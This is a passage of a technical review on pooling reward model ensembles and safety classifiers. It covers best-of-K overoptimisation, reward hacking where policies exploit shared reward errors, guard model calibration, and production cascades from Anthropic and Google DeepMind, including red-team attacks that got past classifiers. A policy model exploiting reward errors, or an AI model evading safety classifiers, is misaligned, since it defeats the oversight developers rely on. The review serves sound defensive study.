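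| b | Exact formula | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | −20.33 |

Hahami and colleagues note that the approximation can fall below the minimum, which no weighting of the members could justify. They still recommend it for small ensembles, because these have too few members to estimate the later terms of the series. They also estimate the variance by dividing by J − 1 instead of J, which lowers the result for b = 1 to −0.5.

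Oddly, the variance penalty can also make the penalised reward fall when one member's reward rises and the others stay the same. If the third member's reward rises from 6 to 9, the penalised reward falls from 0.67 to −2.33. The value from the exact formula rises slightly, from 1.780 to 1.785.

### Why optimisation differs from forecasting

With reward models, the pooled reward affects which answers appear, whereas a forecaster's errors do not affect which questions the forecaster gets. The simplest way to use the pooled reward is best-of-K selection, in which a language model writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead trains the language model, called the policy, to produce high-reward answers more often. Most developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

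Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets a higher reward than any good answer. A test on ordinary answers would barely register this error because it affects only 0.1% of them. But best-of-64 selection returns such an answer 6% of the time, best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time, and best-of-12,500 almost always does. A pool can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary answers but very badly calibrated on the answers it selects.

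*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-K depends on the rewards only through their ranks. For a continuous score, the selected answer's rank u in the full score distribution, scaled from 0 to 1, has density K·u^(K−1). With 64 answers, the selected one is in the top 1% of that distribution nearly half the time. Averages over all answers, such as ordinary calibration error, give this region little weight.

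Whether more search eventually does harm depends on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues study rewards that equal an answer's true quality, which is bounded above and below, plus an error.

| Errors | Quality of the selected answer as K grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all answers | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially | Levels off above the average answer |
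| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, with the largest spread for bad answers | Can fall below that of a random answer |

A very high reward can come from a good answer or a large error. If errors are normally distributed, larger errors quickly become much less likely, so a good answer becomes the better explanation. If errors are heavy-tailed, a slightly larger error is almost as likely, so an extreme reward carries almost no information about quality.

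Such failures were rare in Gui and colleagues' tests on real answers. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and the few failures were all in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, one reward model failed clearly when it was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6 percentage points lower at best-of-256. When the model was also given the questions, there was no statistically clear fall. These tests used single reward models, and most involved much less search than training does.

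### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, because they needed a true reward that they could measure cheaply. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

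They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. All three pooling rules improved the true reward over the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, stronger selection by the mean eventually lowered the true reward, which is called overoptimisation, but this did not happen with the worst case or the variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues also added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

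In the experiments with noisy labels, the variance among the members' rewards grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times that level under the variance penalty. Training on the mean therefore led the policy towards answers that some members overrated, and the penalty largely prevented this.

This design used the 7-billion-parameter model as the ground truth, so any bias in that model counted as correct. The experiment therefore could not detect errors that a real ensemble would share with its human-labelled data.

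Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and looked for shared errors directly. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also affected the sample of text each model learned from. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, which gave 25 reward models per size with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

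Diversity from pretraining helped more than diversity from the final stage of training. On a Reddit summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with those of the original policy. When the largest reward models made the selection, summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of comparisons, those chosen by an ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble with separate pretraining won 90%. Each ensemble averaged its five members' rewards.

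The mean usually performed best or nearly best in these experiments, and the minimum was generally worse. This differs from Coste and colleagues' results, perhaps because Eisenstein and colleagues searched much less, selecting from at most 64 answers, and did not add artificial label noise.

Several failures persisted even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on individual members changed in the same direction, so averaging the members could not prevent these changes.

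Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scores of ensemble members differ mainly on borderline cases. Far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and it also missed some failures. When they used a language model that had not been trained on that data, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

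### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab separate each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that is its own. If the members have a common zero point, the own parts are independent of each other and of c, and each has the same variance, then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, so the shared error does not affect it. If four members have a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.1, their expected disagreement is 0.075 and the variance of their average error is 1.025. If they instead have no shared error and individual errors with variance 1, their expected disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.75, but the variance of their average error is only 0.25.

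No other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, changes the shared error but leaves all the scores the same. For example, if three members all give an answer a score of 6, its true quality could be 6 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 5.

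An outside measure of quality, such as a stronger model's score, can reveal the error that the members share. But if the developer subtracts that score from every member's score, the stronger model's mistakes enter all the differences and look like shared error too. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. The covariance between the two sets of differences then excludes both measures' errors. Such measures are hard to find in practice. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

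### How fast search can exploit the remaining error

Afrin and Shihab also bound how much best-of-K selection can gain from the members' errors. Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors of the pooled scores for K answers. Assume that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v, in the sense that E[e^(tz)] ≤ e^(t²v/2) for every t. For any positive t, the largest error satisfies

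E[max z] ≤ (1/t) ln(E[e^(tz₁)] + … + E[e^(tz_K)]) ≤ (ln K)/t + tv/2.

The first step uses the fact that the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Choosing t = √(2 ln K / v) makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v ln K).

Ignoring any offset shared by all answers to the prompt, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this amount on average. Its true quality is lower than the best candidate's by at most twice this amount, because the selected answer can be chosen over a better one only if the difference between their errors is at least as large as the difference in quality.

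The bound grows slowly with the number of answers searched, but it falls slowly as members are added. If four members have errors of variance 1 and correlation 0.5, v is 0.625, and the bound is 2.08 for 32 answers and 2.94 for 1,024. With unlimited members at the same correlation, v falls only to 0.5, and the bound for 32 answers is 1.86. With four independent members, the bound for 32 answers would be 1.32.

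The square-root growth is known to be exact only for the largest of many independent, normally distributed errors. The loss of quality can be much smaller than its bound, and in simulations with normal errors it never exceeded 12% of the bound. But the bound depends on the assumption about tails, because heavy-tailed errors can grow much faster with search. The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors of each new answer still meet the tail condition given everything seen so far. A policy that has learned what the ensemble overrates can violate that condition.

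Afrin and Shihab's tests on real reward models gave modest results. In one audit, an ensemble of four models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones by the effective-number formula. Another test compared six ways of choosing from 32 answers to mathematics problems, using ensembles of up to five models. The table shows results for four of these methods on the 120 test problems.

| Rule | Problems where the selected answer was correct |
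|---|---|
| Best single member | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

The two pessimistic rules each differed from the mean by one problem solved, and no rule was statistically distinguishable from the mean. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but every rule chose a wrong answer for most of those problems. The policy was a very small model that solved about 3% of the problems in a single attempt, so the results may not carry over to stronger models.

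Averaged over all possible panels, a panel of five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single member did. The gap between an answer's score and its true quality shrank more clearly. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption about tails if the scores have known limits. With only 80 pairs of answers to estimate the variance, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out, and they calculated that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

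### Convergence to a shared bias

In reinforcement learning, the penalty for moving away from the original model determines how strongly the policy exploits an error. If the penalty has weight λ, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward/λ).

An answer that the reward model overrates by d therefore gets e^(d/λ) times too much weight. Suppose all answers are equally good, but one kind makes up 0.1% of the original model's output and the reward model overrates it by 2. Its share rises to 0.7% with λ = 1 and to 96% with λ = 0.2.

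Averaging can prevent this if only one member makes the mistake. In an ensemble of five, the average reward is then too high by 0.4, and with λ = 0.2 the share of such answers is 0.7% instead of 96%. If all five members make the mistake, the share is still 96%.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result. It treats the members as independent draws from a training process, as when a developer repeats the same training with new random seeds. As the number of members n grows, the expected true reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model. The difference shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. The policy therefore approaches the best one possible if the average reward model is right, but if that model is biased, adding members brings the policy closer to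 the one that the biased rewards produce.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the shared failures that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, but they ran no ensemble experiments. The rate is also of little help in working out how many members a developer needs, because the constant in front of 1/√n can exceed 100,000 in the worst case for rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.2.

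### When pessimism helps and when it backfires

Penalising disagreement can lead an ensemble to select an answer that all its members overrate. Suppose three members give a good answer rewards of 5, 7 and 9, but all overrate a bad answer in the same way and give it 6.

| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 6 |
| Minimum | 5 | 6 |
| Exact formula, b = 1 | 5.96 | 6 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 5.67 | 6 |

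Only the mean selects the good answer. The pessimistic rules would have helped if the members had disagreed because one of them overrated a bad answer, as in many of Coste and colleagues' cases.

Reward hacking occurs when a system gains reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer such incidents after discounting rewards where models or annotators disagreed. The experiments used simple simulated environments and simulated annotators. The method assumes that the amount of disagreement limits the size of the reward error, which fails if the models or annotators share an error.

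A pessimistic penalty is more likely to work against errors that the reward models share if it is based on something other than their disagreement. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise answers that are unlike the policy's usual ones. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward. This error is larger on unusual answers. The table gives accuracy at the best value of K and at K = 512.

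| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although the small network was trained only on GSM8K answers. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so part of the gain came from giving less weight to a poor reward model. The penalty also cannot detect errors on answers that look typical. Yu and colleagues used one reward model at a time, so it is unclear how much the penalty would add to an ensemble.

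Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at an earlier stage of training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of a policy on preference data, with increasingly strong pressure to stay close to the original model, then trained each version further on the scores of three reward models. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy on mathematics problems. It rose from 31.1 for the least conservative version to 43.0 and 145.8 for the others.

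This is weak evidence against pessimism. Three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The reward was behind accuracy for most of training, and the measure excludes those periods. The experiment also varied how conservatively the policy was first trained, not how the three rewards were pooled.

Labelled answers offer a more direct way to limit the damage. Gui and colleagues use one half of the labelled data to check whether the highest-scoring answers to a task are worse than average. If so, they choose a maximum K on that half and test on the other half whether the limit helps. The check and the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help. The check covers only as many answers per prompt as the labelled data contain, so an audit with 32 answers per prompt cannot rule out a fall in quality at best-of-1,000.

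## Safety classifiers in benchmarks and in production

The operator of several safety classifiers usually chooses an action by comparing their pooled estimate with a threshold. With the earlier losses of 4 for answering a harmful request and 1 for blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 0.2. At this threshold, the pooling rules lead to different actions on the request that the three classifiers rate at 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60.

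| Rule | Pooled value | Flags the request at 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.24 | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.13 | No |
| Upper probability | 0.60 | Yes |
| Lower probability | 0.02 | No |

The upper probability exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one member's estimate does, so an operator who uses it flags a request whenever any member flags it. The lower probability exceeds the threshold only when every member's estimate does. For a single yes/no label, linear and logarithmic pools flag every request that all members flag, and never flag one that no member flags.

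With a threshold of 0.1, the logarithmic pool would flag this request too. Operators often set each pool's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of ordinary traffic, and then only the pool's ranking of requests matters. The two pools can also rank requests differently. If all three classifiers give a second request 0.20, the linear pool ranks it as less risky than the first (0.20 against 0.24), while the logarithmic pool ranks it as riskier (0.20 against 0.13).

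### Allow, escalate or block

An interval lets the operator escalate a request as well as allow or block it. If the whole interval is below 0.2, every weighted average of the members' estimates is also below 0.2, and the operator allows the request. If the whole interval is above 0.2, the operator blocks it. An interval such as 0.02 to 0.60 contains the 0.2 threshold, so the decision depends on the weights, and the operator escalates the request to a human reviewer or a more expensive classifier.

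An operator can also use a single probability to choose among three actions by setting two thresholds. If review has a loss of 0.5, as before, answering has the lowest expected loss when the probability is below 0.125, blocking when it is above 0.5, and review when it is in between.

| Reports | Interval with a threshold of 0.2 | Average with thresholds of 0.125 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 | Escalate | Escalate |
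| 0.01, 0.01, 0.25 | Escalate | Allow |
| 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | Allow | Escalate |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | Block | Escalate |

The interval rule escalates requests on which the members disagree, while the average escalates requests of moderate risk. The interval rule therefore allows a request that all three members rate at 0.18, even though answering it has an expected loss of 0.72 and reviewing it has a loss of 0.5. An operator can correct this by allowing a request only if the interval's upper end is below 0.125 and blocking it only if the lower end is above 0.5, but this sends more requests to review. A single extreme member can also increase reviews. For example, a faulty classifier that always returned 0.99 would prevent the interval rule from ever allowing a request.

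### Flagging when any member flags

Suppose each of three classifiers flags 0.1% of harmless requests. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the events that each one flags a given harmless request, then

largest of P(A₁), P(A₂), P(A₃) ≤ P(at least one flags) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃).

The first inequality holds because the any-member rule flags every request that any member flags. The second holds because adding up the members' false alarms counts each of the rule's false alarms at least once. The rule's false-alarm rate is therefore between 0.1% and 0.3%, however the members depend on one another. It is 0.1% if they all flag the same harmless requests and 0.3% if no two of them ever flag the same one. Independent members give 0.2997%, so independence is almost the worst case at such low rates. If all members use the same threshold, the false-alarm rate of any linear or logarithmic pool at that threshold is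 also at most 0.3%, because these pools flag a request only if some member does.

The any-member rule misses a harmful request only if every member misses it, so it never misses more than its best member would at the same threshold. How much it gains depends on how often the members fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the rate at which two members both miss as

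p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the members' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% of harmful requests, both miss 1% with no correlation, 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 10% if they always fail together.

The operator can keep total false alarms to at most 0.1%, however the members' false alarms overlap, by allowing each of three members a third of that rate, which is the Bonferroni correction again. Each member then needs a higher threshold and misses more harm. The table gives miss rates for a simple model in which each classifier's score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harm the classifier recognises. Every method keeps false alarms to at most 0.1%.

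| Three classifiers | Best single classifier | Any member flags | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, and all recognise the harm | 18% | 2.1% | 0.006% |
| Copies of one another | 18% | 28% | 18% |
| Independent, but only one recognises the harm | 18% | 28% | 78% |

Averaging is far better when every classifier picks up some sign of the harm, because the noise cancels. The any-member rule is better when only one classifier can recognise the harm, as when only one can read images. When the classifiers are copies of each other, the any-member rule does worse than a single classifier, because the Bonferroni correction makes each threshold stricter to allow for extra false alarms that copies don't add.

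In practice, the gain from a second classifier depends on which one the operator adds. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested other classifiers as checks on a main one, using 49 inputs that attack methods had altered to get past it. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 37 of them. The best check flagged 46, so three got past both it and the main classifier.

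The bound on false alarms also assumes that members only evaluate requests and do not change one another's inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small language model, including a classifier, two detectors that read the model's internal states, and an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Individual safeguards caused 8% to 39% of the prompts to be refused, and 60% were refused under at least one safeguard. The combined system refused 83%, including 23 prompts that were not refused under any single safeguard, because some safeguards alter how the model generates its answer.

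The full system refused more harmless prompts than its classifier alone, which refused 26% of them, but the extra refusals added little protection. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded 2% of the time against the full system and 3% of the time against the classifier alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### How well guard models are calibrated

A threshold of 0.2 derived from losses makes sense only if a score of 0.2 means a 20% chance of harm. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores of 13 guard models match probabilities in this way. Guard models are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows averages over seven datasets for six of them, with calibration error in percentage points.

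| Guard model | Calibration error | Lowest and highest error by dataset | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 1.9 to 16.0 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 2.5 to 26.6 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.8 | 2.5 to 29.5 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9 | 2.5 to 21.1 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 3.4 to 27.1 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
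| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8 | 3.3 to 65.4 | 0.207 | 0.63 |

Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures. It hides parts of the text and compares how well it can reconstruct them under the labels "safe" and "unsafe", whereas most guard models predict the label from the text.

Llama Guard 4 has a log loss of 1.69, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that always outputs 0.5. But its Brier score is much better than the 0.25 that such a model would get. This combination suggests that a small number of its predictions are extremely confident and wrong.

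Such errors do more damage when an operator averages logits (a logarithmic pool) than when it averages probabilities. Suppose two guard models output 0.10 and a third outputs 0.999, but only 90% of the requests that the third scores at 0.999 are harmful.

| Pool | With the raw report of 0.999 | With a corrected report of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Logarithmic | 0.70 | 0.32 |

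The correction barely changes the linear pool but more than halves the logarithmic one, so an operator who averages logits has more reason to recalibrate the member models first.

The models also err in different directions. Granite Guardian 2B flagged 72% of the harmless prompts in one dataset as unsafe. ShieldGemma 27B flagged only 2% of them, but it scored a set of model answers so low that a threshold of 0.5 missed most of the harmful ones. Averaging two such models may cancel some of their errors on one kind of traffic but not on another. The wide ranges in the table suggest that a correction fitted to one dataset may fail on another.

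Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful text than most real traffic, so raw scores can also be misleading in production. LLaDA-Guard converts its score to a probability by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful and the score is otherwise right, a reported probability of 90% corresponds to an actual probability of about 0.9%.

Guard models are also poor at forecasting whether an unfinished answer will turn out to be unsafe. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, had language models complete each partial answer 16 times and used the share of unsafe completions as the target. ProbGuard, a model trained for this task, had an average squared error about 91% lower than Llama Guard 3's and 81% lower than ShieldGemma's. The comparison favours ProbGuard because the other two models were designed to judge complete text.

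### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, that pools two classifiers by averaging their logits. The safeguard is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations as the model writes its answer. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed these activations. The second is a separate, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic fine-tuned to classify the request and the answer together.

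The system works in two stages. The probe scores every exchange, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the system runs the external classifier and computes

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier,

where each z is a logit. If the two logits correspond to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the pooled logit is 0.83, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70. A linear pool with the same weights would give 0.63.

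The weights of 0.55 and 0.45 do not necessarily mean that the probe is slightly more trustworthy. If the external classifier's logits were twice as large as they should be, a weight of 0.45 would have the same effect as a weight of 0.90 on correctly scaled logits. A constant error in either logit matters less, because the operator can cancel it by moving the refusal threshold.

A harmful exchange gets through if the probe fails to escalate it or if the pooled score is too low. The cascade therefore misses every harmful exchange that the probe fails to escalate, because the external classifier runs only on escalated exchanges. However, the operator can set a low threshold for the probe, since a false alarm at that stage uses some computation but does not cause a refusal.

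Cunningham and colleagues compared the pool with its members on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system's safeguards. They set each system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, which did almost as well as the external classifier. The pair did substantially better than either member, and better than a pair of external classifiers. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the external classifier's was lower than that between the two external classifiers' scores. This fits the theory that averaging is more useful when errors are less correlated.

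The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure success, which biases the results in favour of the pools. The bias is probably small for the probe and classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the full system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic alongside the existing safeguards. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries, or fewer than one in 100 of those escalated. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. The figures in the last two columns come from red-teaming.

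| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two external classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then the pooled pair | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

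The new system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier and an eighth of that of the earlier two-stage design. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with its original system to 0.05%, but two other designs in the table refused even less. Those designs guarded other models at other times, so the small difference may not come from the classifiers.

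### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, combine a probe with a language model in a different way. Their aim is to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe reads the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and a second language model can classify the same request from a written instruction. The cascade has two thresholds:

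- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the system allows the request;
- if the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the request;
- if the score is between the two, the language model decides.

This rule switches between members, giving all the weight to one at a time. It flags a harmless request only if the probe's score reaches the upper threshold or the language model flags it. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most the sum of the rates of these two events, by the same argument as for the any-member rule.

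Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a weighted error in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table shows this error on their test data and two of the rates used to calculate it.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Short, ordinary prompts flagged | Attacks spread over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 13.5% |
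| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 20.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 27.4% |

Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could also beat Flash alone at about one fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for the cost saving than for the accuracy gain. A classifier with a weighted error near 2% can still miss a large share of some kinds of attack, as the last column shows.

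Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment. The paper's error rates and costs come from test sets, so they do not measure how often the deployed probes flag ordinary users.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

In Anthropic's production data, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it wrongly refused at most that share. Nobody labelled the unflagged exchanges, so the number of harmful ones among them is unknown.

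Red-teaming provides only a little evidence about missed attacks. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is one in 198,000 queries, or 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four systems. If the queries were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the observed rate for any of the earlier designs. The campaigns also differed in their questions and rewards. No participant found an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, which is encouraging but does not show that others would also fail.

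Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that red-teaming guard classifiers can establish only that the attacks people tried have failed. They looked for a stronger guarantee by drawing boxes around the internal representations of known toxic texts and checking mathematically whether a classifier would flag every point inside. All three classifiers they trained for the purpose failed this check, though none was a deployed system. Some of the unflagged points may not correspond to any real text, so the result shows that the guarantee is missing but does not prove that an attack exists.

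The published results for Anthropic's and Google's systems leave several other guarantees unproved. They do not show that a pooled score is a calibrated probability of harm, since the operators chose thresholds by error and refusal rates. They also give no bound on how often the probe and the external classifier fail together on a new kind of attack. The ln N bound on regret against the best member does not apply to Anthropic's formula, because its weights are fixed. The e-value bound on false alarms does not apply either, because it covers averages of valid e-values, not averages of logits.

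A cascade can also lose external Bayesianity, even though a logarithmic pool has it. Suppose the probe escalates an exchange when its log odds exceed −1, and otherwise its own score is final. The probe gives −1.2 and the external classifier would give −4. New evidence then doubles the odds of harm, which adds 0.69 to each log odds. If the operator updates the final score, it rises from −1.2 to −0.51. If the operator updates the members first, the probe's score rises to −0.51, the system escalates the exchange, and the pooled score is −1.77. The same evidence therefore gives a probability of harm of 0.38 when the operator updates the final score and 0.15 when the operator updates the members first.
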